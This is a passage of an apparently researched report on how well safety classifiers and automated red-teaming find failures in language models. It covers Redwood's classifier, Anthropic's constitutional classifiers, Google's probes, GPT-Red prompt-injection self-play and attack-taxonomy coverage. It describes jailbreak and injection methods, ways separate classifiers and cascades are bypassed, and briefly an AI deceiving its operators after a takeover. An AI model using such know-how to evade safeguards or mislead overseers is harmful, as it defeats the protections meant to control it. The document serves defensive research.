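Adversarial training doubled the time people needed to find a rewrite that fooled the classifier. The improvement without the tool is encouraging because it suggests that the classifier had not merely learned to resist the tool's word replacements. The last classifier also caught most of the rewrites written to fool earlier versions. But rewrites that fooled the last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so the remaining weaknesses had mostly been there from the start.

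The value of doubling the time needed to find a failure depends on the starting point. The team estimated that 13 minutes of a contractor's time cost about $8, so the cost of finding a failure rose from about $8 to about $16. One reader of the first report had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough that an unaided person could not find a failure.

The first report also overstated the tool's power. It compared the $8 with the $10,000 it would cost to label random outputs until a failure turned up. Another reader objected that a fairer comparison would be with people searching without the tool. When the team measured this, the tool saved contractors 35–41% of their time.

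### The team's reassessment

The paper reported that the remaining failures seemed less serious after adversarial training, based on one researcher's ratings of ten rewrites per classifier. Of these, the worst against the first classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst against the last only implied that someone's father had died.

After publication, a member of the team attacked the last classifier with the same tool. In about 40 minutes, he wrote a sentence in which a character plainly dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, below the threshold of 0.18%. The final version of the paper contains a similar example, which took about an hour to find. It begins "His heart exploded, and he died instantly" and continues with an irrelevant list of camouflaged ships and disguised pilots.

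The team then wrote that they had fallen well short of their aim. Adversarial training had neither reduced the failure rate on random outputs nor eliminated the most serious failures. They said the tone of their first blog post was too positive, regretted giving a misleading impression, and added a notice to the post. Ziegler had already told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". But the team did not see the project as proof that adversarial training fails, because poor choices in their own training process could explain the results.

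A follow-up analysis found that the classifier had learned surprisingly little from the rewrites. At a threshold of 0.5, it classified more than 99% of the rewrites in the validation set, which it had not trained on, as harmless, even though 79% of the training rewrites were labeled injurious. (The paper's figure is 62%, and the difference may come from counting "unsure" as injurious.) The classifier still missed very few of the validation rewrites at its much stricter working threshold, because nearly all of them scored high enough to be blocked but below 0.5.

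The team concluded that the classifier had failed to fit its adversarial examples. The 99% figure doesn't quite prove this, because a classifier that had only memorised the training rewrites could also fail on new ones. Memorisation seems unlikely, though, since training made only one pass through the data, with injurious snippets repeated up to five times.

The team also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise the style of the attacks. Rewriting a sentence word by word often makes it sound odd, and a classifier can block odd sentences without detecting that anyone is hurt. That would explain the low but sufficient scores, and why a failure in a different style could still get through. But a classifier that was poor at recognising injuries would produce similar scores. One could test between these explanations by checking whether harmless rewrites in the same style received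 similar scores.

### Which explanations fit the evidence?

**The model may have been too small.** Early in the project, the classifier accepted a continuation in which priests casting deadly spells at a character "were successful". Smaller language models continued the story as if nothing bad had happened, while the largest GPT-3 model recognised the harm. GPT-3 also recognised the injury in a version of the exploding-character example when a reader had it go through the text step by step. The team replied that this was unsurprising, because they had found the example by attacking their own classifier. They said a larger model would have different weaknesses, and the useful test would be how long the same attack took to find them. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do substantially better but still to misinterpret some things that people understand.

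**The training data may have contained too few examples.** About 6,400 clear injuries is a small number for learning every indirect way of describing harm. The team repeated the adversarial examples three to five times in training, with almost no effect. But repetition adds no variety, so new examples might still have helped.

The experiments can't separate these two explanations. All four classifiers were the same size, and each round changed both the type and the number of adversarial examples. Training a larger model on the same data, or the same model on half the rewrites, would have given a clearer answer.

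**The attackers may have searched too narrowly.** The evidence for this is much stronger, because a researcher using the contractors' tool found a kind of failure that the contractors had rarely produced. Surge AI said its workers found a few successful tactics, such as poetic descriptions, and then tried variations on them. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting the final set of rewrites, so a tactic could keep working for a long time. The instructions also encouraged borderline cases. Contractors had to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the snippet, and the easiest way was to make the injury barely noticeable.

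The training data contained so few disguised descriptions of blatant injuries because the contractors searched narrowly. But the classifier learned little from the examples it had, so it might not have learned to catch these injuries even if the contractors had found more.

The definition of injury may have been too vague. The first two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary snippets but on 10.2% of the adversarial test examples. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, the test labels had no "unsure" option, so many borderline rewrites counted as injuries. The 26 or 44 minutes may therefore partly measure how long it takes to find an ambiguous example.

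Vagueness also limits what the test on ordinary outputs can show. Labellers disagreed on 391 snippets (0.39%), nearly 200 times the number of misses. If the third labeller wrongly marked even a few of those as harmless, and the classifier accepted them, the true number of misses would be several times higher. But vagueness can't explain the failure on the character whose heart exploded, which is clearly an injury.

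Ziegler told Filan that he wished the team had tested against a strict definition of injury and trained against a wider one, which would have left a margin of safety. The team also thought it should have updated the classifier much more often and rewarded contractors for finding the most blatant failures.

They also had a more basic objection to the task. A classifier could fail by misunderstanding a sentence, but the catastrophes that concerned them, such as an AI system taking over its data centre and feeding its operators false information, would take skill. A better version of the task would count only vividly described injuries as failures and train the generator to avoid them, so that a model too weak to write such a description would almost never fail. That would have meant starting almost from scratch, so the team moved on to simpler tasks in which a program could check for failures.

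## How complete are the classifiers that guard deployed models?

Redwood Research wanted a classifier that missed no injuries. Companies that sell access to language models now run similar classifiers to guard against jailbreaks, which are ways of writing a request for forbidden help so that the safeguards fail. A universal jailbreak works on most or all of the forbidden questions in a subject, so whoever has one can use the model almost as if it had no safeguards. Developers mainly try to make universal jailbreaks hard to find, and they accept that some individual answers will get through.

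Building a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't check whether the model's advice is correct. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that a novice therefore needs reliable, detailed answers to nearly every question along the way, and that only a universal jailbreak provides them.

### Training a classifier from written rules

Sharma and colleagues built their system at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. They then produced training data from the list:

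1. A language model without safety training writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and applies known jailbreak techniques to them, so that the same content appears in many forms.
3. A language model reads descriptions of known techniques and writes new attacks.
4. The developers add a large pool of harmless text to limit false alarms.

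Redwood's contractors searched for failures unsystematically, whereas this method produces examples for every subject on the list. It covers disguises less systematically than subjects, because the disguises come from techniques that someone has already described or that a model can derive from those techniques.

The system has one classifier that reads the user's input and another that reads the model's output as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. One high score is enough to end an answer, so training gradually switches from using the score at each token to using the highest score so far.

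### The first red-team test

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively participated. A language model graded the answers against key facts taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted if it earned at least half of the unguarded model's average score.

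Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports the participants submitted answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When answers had to match the unguarded model's level of detail, no report answered more than five.

The participants did get some harmful information. They answered the most resistant question in only four reports, and the easiest in more than 30. Many of the best-scoring reports earned their points with long or general answers that Sharma and colleagues consider much less useful than the unguarded model's. One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had correctly flagged the answer, and a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after that.

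The prototype that provided this protection refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The paper's better-known figures, an extra 0.38% of traffic refused and 23.7% more computing, are for a later version that covered only chemical weapons. That version blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone, but no human red team attacked it. The paper therefore doesn't show that one system could both withstand thousands of hours of human attack and refuse few harmless requests.

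Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random sample of the red team's prompts with different safeguards. The model gave harmful answers to about 14% of them with only its safety training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Together, the classifiers stopped about 96% of the harmful answers that safety training had allowed. This measures coverage by frequency, but only for prompts that one group of attackers wrote for ten questions.

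### What separate classifiers missed

Further testing exposed two classes of failure. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced both to the use of separate classifiers for input and output. In one class, the classifier did not detect the harmful request from the input alone. In the other, the output looked harmless without the input.

More training could not fully fix the second weakness. An output classifier that sees only the answer has to give it the same score whether the question makes it harmless or harmful. Chen and colleagues' pseudorandom strings posed a similar problem, because only someone with the seed could recognise them.

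These bypasses often make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on difficult science questions, which the model normally answered with 74% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The difference worried them because it suggests that attackers could find a bypass that reduces accuracy even less.

Their fix was an "exchange classifier", which first reads the input and then rereads the conversation as the answer grows. They took the kind of classifier they already used for inputs and, without training it specially, showed it the whole exchange. This increased the computation the safeguards needed by 50%.

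### Making the check cheaper

To reduce running costs, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the large one. The small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the large one, and only the large one can refuse a request. With newer models and more efficient software, this two-stage cascade cost about 28% as much to run as the original pair of classifiers.

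The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model generates text, it computes many numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score, called a logit. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

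Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole conversation. Suppose that two conversations start with the same harmless explanation and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues first average the logits over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't trigger a refusal. They then give the error at token $t$ the weight

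$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{s}\exp(\bar z_s/\tau)}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged logit and $\tau$ is a constant, which they set to 1. If the logit is −4 in the opening and +2 in the harmful part, each token in the harmful part gets about 400 times the weight. The probe can then score the opening as harmless at almost no penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation also gets a large weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

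In the finished system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their logits, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the combination worked better than either part alone. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the larger classifier's than a second classifier's scores did, so the probe and the larger classifier could each catch some of the other's misses.

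A cascade can't catch an attack that its first stage scores as clearly harmless, because the second stage is never run on it. For the version with two separate classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from their own red-teaming, but a new kind of attack could still score below that threshold.

### Do the counts show an improvement?

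Cunningham and colleagues had red teams attack all four systems. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack method got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The intervals in the table are calculated from their counts.

| System | Vulnerabilities / queries | Per thousand queries | 95% interval | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
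|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 / 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 / 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 / 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 / 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The lower limit of the interval is the expected number at which there would be a 2.5% chance of finding the observed count or more, and the upper limit is the expected number at which there would be a 2.5% chance of finding the observed count or fewer. For two vulnerabilities, the interval runs from 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing these limits by 226 gives the interval for the rate per thousand queries.

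All four intervals include a rate of 0.015, but the systems' true rates could still differ. The original pair and the exchange classifier had 15 vulnerabilities between them, and the exchange classifier received about a quarter of the queries. If the two were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 about 25% of the time. The same calculation for the final system gives 15%. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a result at least that favourable would occur by chance between 4% and 5% of the time. This is modest evidence that the newer designs are better as a group, but too weak to rank them.

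The true uncertainty is larger, because the tests differed and the discoveries were not independent, since a participant who finds one method can vary it to find another. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants practice questions with their marking guides. These changes probably made discoveries more likely, but Anthropic also cut the rewards for methods that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from looking for them. Computing fell by a factor of nearly 30 from the first system to the last, so the evidence for reduced computing is much stronger than the evidence for better protection.

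The table also shows how much the 2025 result depended on the prototype's refusal rate. The pair of classifiers tested here had the same basic design but refused only 0.073% of traffic. Four of the 13 methods that beat the pair got answers to all eight questions, and the methods took an average of 27 hours to find. The two versions also used different models, so the refusal threshold may not explain the whole difference.

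### What "no universal jailbreak found" measures

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. None found a method that got answers to all eight questions, and the one high-risk vulnerability took its finder 30 hours. That figure excludes the time spent by people who found nothing, so one discovery in 1,736 hours is a fairer measure of the effort needed. With only one discovery, though, the interval is very wide, from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000.

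Neither figure measures the share of possible failures that the classifier detects. A random search takes longer when the classifier misses fewer kinds of attack, but also when each attempt is slower. A time of 30 hours could mean that the classifier misses 10% of the kinds and each takes three hours to try, or that it misses 0.1% and each takes under two minutes. Real attackers start with whatever seems most promising, so the time also depends on whether the gaps are where experienced people look first.

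How complete the cascade appears can depend heavily on who searches for failures. Participants in the bounty programme found no method that got the system to answer all eight questions. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Counting vulnerabilities per query has a similar weakness. An attacker who uses a program to send thousands of variations will have a low success rate per query, even if the program finds a serious failure in an afternoon. The count also excludes smaller failures. A method that reliably gets answers to five of the eight questions is not a high-risk vulnerability under Cunningham and colleagues' definition, although the answers could still be dangerous.

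Anthropic tested the final system on a month of ordinary traffic in a "shadow deployment", in which the classifier scores queries without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries, so it would have refused 500 of every million. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so the false alarm rate could be lower than 0.05%. The flag rate does not measure how many harmful queries the system missed.

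The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak is still a useful measure for a company that wants to deter attackers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of many steps, where an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. They base that figure on their most successful red-teamer. If a process needs detailed answers at ten steps and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a simplification. A method that works for one question often works for others, so the actual chance is higher.

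### Miss rates by type of attack

Google has published something closer to a measure of coverage. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and reported how many each probe missed in five separate sets of attacks. Their work informed the probes that Google now uses with Gemini, its main language model.

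The table compares three detectors: a simple linear probe, the probe Kramár and colleagues chose for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they instructed to act as a classifier.

| Attacks missed | Simple linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests within very long inputs | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
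| Requests altered by published jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests disguised by a language model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe fails on long inputs because it averages its scores over all the tokens. Fifty suspicious tokens in an input of 900,000 barely change the average. Taking the highest score instead solves this, but a long input has more chances to produce a high score by accident. One probe of this type missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long inputs. The chosen probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which lowers the false-alarm rate on long inputs to 1.2%.

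If each of the five sets of attacks counts as one kind of failure, and reliable detection means catching at least 95% of a set, the chosen probe reliably detects two of the five kinds. Its worst-case coverage is 58%. Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably detects none of them, but its worst-case coverage is higher, at 79%. The five sets are only a rough list of kinds of failure, and Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors account for some of the misses.

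A single overall score hides these differences. Kramár and colleagues combined false alarms and misses into a weighted error rate, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The chosen probe's error rate was 2.6%, even though it missed 42% of the disguised requests. This weighting suits a product whose users rarely ask for anything harmful, but it makes the score a poor guide to what an attacker could do.

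Requests about cyberattacks are also hard to classify because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. The chosen probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests but 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. Lowering the threshold to catch more disguised attacks would block more of these harmless questions.

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade that sent an input to Gemini 2.5 Flash when the probe was uncertain, which happened for about 8% of inputs. The cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. They state that none of their techniques significantly reduces the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

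### How long experts need to find a bypass

The most consistent outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 leading AI systems. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute says it found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems answered almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

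The time needed to break the models' safeguards varied widely. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart, both with safeguards against biological misuse. The first took ten minutes to break with a publicly known method, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new one. The institute attributes such progress to added layers of defence, including real-time monitors such as Anthropic's classifiers. It found little connection between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

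Good protection in one subject often did not extend to others. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, put the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, according to the summary of his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). This difference is partly deliberate, since a company may build a classifier for a single subject. But UK AISI also found gaps within subjects, where some models answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak. Measuring the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, which was seven hours, would not reveal such a gap.

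Results from 2026 are similar. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI's red team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT after about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute, while evaluating GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model, found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. In February, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours experts need to find a jailbreak are a less useful measure of a system's defenses once a program can do much of the searching.

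*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, measures the attacker's cost in dollars instead. FAR.AI automatically combined known techniques into many attacks and ran them against four models in July. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Finding one cost $24 for Grok 4.5 in its weakest subject and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

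The $14,000 figure is a lower limit for one search method. FAR.AI held back some attacks and assumed a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert using the same tools found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The figure also applies only to the version tested. The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June over a cybersecurity jailbreak, and users regained access on July 1 after Anthropic dealt with it, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. FAR.AI published its result four weeks later.

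OpenAI reports a different measure, refusal rate, for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI credits the gain to new training of the model itself. GPT-5.6 already had classifiers that read the model's activations, which may help explain why Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks despite refusing so few requests in this test.

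OpenAI also checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer work. *Safety overview* (2026) adds that OpenAI ran new automated attacks on Astra before release. Retesting old jailbreaks prevents fixed failures from returning, but developers should expect a high score on failures they have already fixed. Only the new attacks can reveal a kind of failure nobody has found.

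## How much of the failure space do automated attackers reach?

Developers leave much of the search for new failures to automated attackers, language models that write an input and use the target model's response to write the next one. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which measures how often the target fails. An attacker that repeats one trick can therefore score as high as one that uses fifty, but a detector trained on the repeated trick would get examples of only one kind of failure.

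### Why a successful attacker repeats itself

Suppose an attacker has three strategies, which succeed 60%, 50% and 5% of the time, and that training gives it one point per success. If it uses strategy $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and that strategy succeeds with probability $s_i$, its expected reward per attempt is

$$\sum_i \pi_i s_i$$

Using all three strategies equally often earns 0.38 points per attempt, and using only the best one earns 0.6. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, therefore pushes the attacker towards the best strategy alone. This narrowing is called mode collapse, and it also happens in GANs. The attacker stops using the strategy that works half the time, although that strategy may expose a different weakness.

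*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) measured how often recent attackers repeat the same techniques when built to succeed as often as possible against AI agents. More than 99% of the successful attacks by CtH, which was trained with reinforcement learning, used the same technique. Five techniques each appeared in at least 76% of the successful attacks by AutoDojo, which uses a language model to improve each attack.

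The reward can also narrow the range of harms an attacker elicits. Many developers reward an attacker whenever a content-safety classifier flags the target's response. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) point out that such an attacker may learn to elicit only profanity, even if the classifier recognises many other harms. They instead gave their attacker a written goal for each attempt and reported its success rate separately for each goal. They also kept some goals out of training to test whether the attacker could pursue new ones.

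### Rewarding variety

According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), automated attackers often either repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that didn't work. OpenAI's method had one model brainstorm specific goals and trained another to pursue them. The attacker's reward had three parts:

- Moderation models judged whether the target's response was harmful.
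- Rules written for the specific goal checked whether the response met it, so the attacker could not substitute an easier failure.
- A diversity reward increased with the difference between the attack and past attempts.

How well the diversity reward works depends on how it measures the difference between attacks. Damianakis and Psounis note that attackers have raised their diversity scores by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. They report that Google rewards the attacker it uses on Gemini 4 for new techniques rather than new wordings, but has not published its list of techniques.

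Another approach keeps the prompt fixed and samples many responses to it. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it nearly always refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. If each response has a chance $\rho$ of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $N$ independent responses is $1-(1-\rho)^N$. For $\rho = 0.5\%$, this chance is 8% with 16 responses and 99% with 1,024.

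Most of those 1,024 responses would be near-identical refusals. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, found a cheaper way to search them:

1. Start 1,024 responses to the same prompt, and stop each after 64 tokens.
2. Keep 256 of them, choosing a set whose members are fluent and far apart in the model's internal representation.
3. Extend these, reduce them to 64 in the same way, extend again and reduce to 16.
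4. Finish the last 16.

The tests of the new method covered four open models with up to 14 billion parameters and four sets of harmful requests. On average, the method's 16 finished responses included an unsafe one for 83% of requests, compared with 45% for 16 ordinary responses. This comparison favours the new method, because the response beginnings it discarded also took computing time. The schedule generates about 94,000 tokens, enough for 184 complete responses of 512 tokens.

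A fairer comparison is with all 1,024 ordinary responses, which included at least one unsafe response for about 96% of requests. A version of the method that finishes 64 responses matched that rate with about a fifth as many tokens. Its unsafe responses were usually more varied than those in ordinary samples, partly because the method selects responses that are far apart. The method works only on requests that somebody has already written, so it can't find harmful requests that nobody has thought of.

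### Training one attacker against many defenders

OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest published attempt to train an attacker (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). It mainly searches for prompt injections, texts that try to make a model follow instructions it should ignore. A direct injection arrives in a chat message and conflicts with higher-priority instructions, such as the developer's. An indirect injection sits in material an agent reads while working, such as an e-mail or a web page.

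GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which the attacker and the defenders train against each other. Each round has seven steps:

1. The training system picks a task, a set of files and a defender model.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak private data.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises. It submits a final version, and the system discards the trial runs.
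4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider could not reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
5. The system inserts the attack into the task and lets the defender continue from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's original task.
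7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender must also complete the task, so it can't win by refusing everything. This requirement works like a limit on a detector's false alarms.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often converged on a narrow class of strategies. Training only the attacker had a similar effect. The attacker became better at beating the defender it trained against but worse against other defenders, and it was more likely to repeat itself.

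Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders, including models that resisted different types of attack. Suppose one strategy succeeds 60% of the time against defender A and 5% against defender B, and another does the reverse. An attacker that always uses the same strategy averages 32.5% across the two, while one that first works out which defender it faces succeeds 60% of the time, so training rewards the attacker for learning both strategies. But if all the defenders share a weakness, one attack can still beat them all, and the attacker has little reason to look for others.

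To check whether the attacks varied, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of the attacker against nine defenders that did not change during training. They then tested the attacks found against each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender's weaknesses. This is only indirect evidence of different kinds of attack, because two versions of the same strategy could also fail to transfer if their wording suited different defenders.

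### What GPT-Red found, and what it left

The final GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much computing as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. OpenAI tested it in scenarios from a public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. It succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). GPT-5.5 without the additional training did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test drafts on the target. Testing drafts therefore probably explains part of GPT-Red's lead.

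The 84% figure measures the share of prepared scenarios in which an attack worked, not the variety of attacks GPT-Red used. Wallace and colleagues judged that variety by reading examples, and they caution that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. However, an early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct injections that OpenAI considered new and that other researchers found independently at about the same time.

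OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.6 in several tests.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.05% |
| Direct injections from the newly discovered class | 4.1% |
| New indirect injections by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% |
| Indirect injections that people wrote for the competition | 0%, after correction of one grading error |
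| Held-out indirect attacks, datasets and domain | 11% to just under 50% |

The newly discovered class succeeded about 80 times as often as GPT-Red's direct injections overall. The ratio is approximate because the two tests used different sets of attacks.

GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in the held-out tests. Wallace and colleagues chose these tests in three ways:

- **Stronger attacks.** They ran each of a set of GPT-Red's attacks several times against a defender. GPT-5.6 trained on the half that succeeded less often, and the test used the other half.
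- **Unfamiliar datasets.** In each broad domain, such as web search, they withheld one dataset with its own tasks and scenarios.
- **An unfamiliar domain.** They withheld all agentic coding, in which the model works with software files and tools.

These tests are deliberately hard, and ambiguous tasks and grading errors cause some of the apparent failures and can keep any model from scoring 100%. The held-out attacks were indirect, while the 0.05% figure is for direct injections, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that an August update from OpenAI also gave higher failure rates for attacks on agents than for direct attacks.

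Even so, the held-out results are the better guide to how GPT-5.6 responds to attacks it was not trained on. They may still overstate its robustness to other attackers, since the stronger attacks tested all came from GPT-Red.

None of these figures is a detection rate, because the defender is the model that does the user's task, and it can resist an attack by ignoring it without flagging anything. A separate detector trained on the same attacks could catch more or fewer of them than the defender resists. OpenAI also uses automated red teaming to improve separate safeguards. For GPT-5.6, it used universal jailbreaks found this way to widen the coverage of its system-level protections.

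### Counting kinds of attack

Damianakis and Psounis use a taxonomy called PIAtlas to measure how many kinds of prompt injection an attacker reaches. PIAtlas sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text. Its six classes divide into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. They define coverage at each level as the share of entries with at least one successful attack.

A taxonomy also shows which classes a test has left out. Let $R_c$ be the share of scenarios in which a model withstands the best attacks from class $c$. If a test tries only the classes in a set $S$, out of all classes $C$, then

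$$\min_{c\in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c\in C} R_c$$

Leaving out a class of attack can only make the model's worst result look better. A general search may also miss attacks within the classes it includes. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, in which the model withstood an unrestricted adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When Google restricted the attacker to a single technique, the model withstood it in only 36% of the same scenarios.

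For each scenario, their own attacker, AutoPI, starts with a fixed template, then writes one attack for each of the taxonomy's 132 sub-techniques and up to three new versions of each attack that fails. It stops at the first success or after 529 attempts. A variant of AutoPI skips the taxonomy and only reworks the template.

Damianakis and Psounis compared both versions with other attackers on 949 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking. They attacked Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. The attacker PIMiner draws on a library of strategies.

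| Attacker | Scenarios with a success | Classes (of 6) | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 10.4% | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 6 | 22 | 48 |
| CtH | 84.1% | 6 | 21 | 38 |
| AutoPI, reworking the template | 68.2% | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| AutoPI, working through the taxonomy | 42.9% | 6 | 31 | 78 |

The success rates come from runs in which the adaptive attackers used roughly equal compute, but the technique counts for PIMiner and CtH come from longer runs. CtH succeeded in about twice as many scenarios as the taxonomy version of AutoPI but used far fewer techniques. The two versions of AutoPI show the same trade-off. CtH is therefore better suited to testing whether an agent is easy to break, and AutoPI to producing varied training data for a detector.

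Coverage also depends on how finely failures are categorized. The same PIMiner attacks cover 100% of the classes, 65% of the techniques and 36% of the sub-techniques. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports full coverage for an attacker that found 47 vulnerabilities, but its list had only six categories, so one success in each would have earned the same score.

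AutoPI has an advantage because it writes attacks from the same taxonomy used to score coverage. To reduce this bias, Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label every attacker's successes from the text alone. The labels matched the target sub-technique for only 73% of the successful attacks from AutoPI's first pass through the taxonomy. Damianakis and Psounis also compared the attackers on equal numbers of successes, since more successes give more chances to cover a technique. With 98 successes each, AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and CtH 16.5. Equalizing the counts made AutoPI's lead over PIMiner much smaller.

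Low coverage can mean that the attacker is narrow or that the target is robust. AutoPI's successes against Claude Haiku 5.5, a harder target, covered only nine techniques, but it succeeded in only six of 97 scenarios. AutoPI tried every sub-technique in the scenarios it failed to break, whereas an attacker that chooses its own strategies may never have tried a technique that is missing from its successes.

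### Exploring and exploiting

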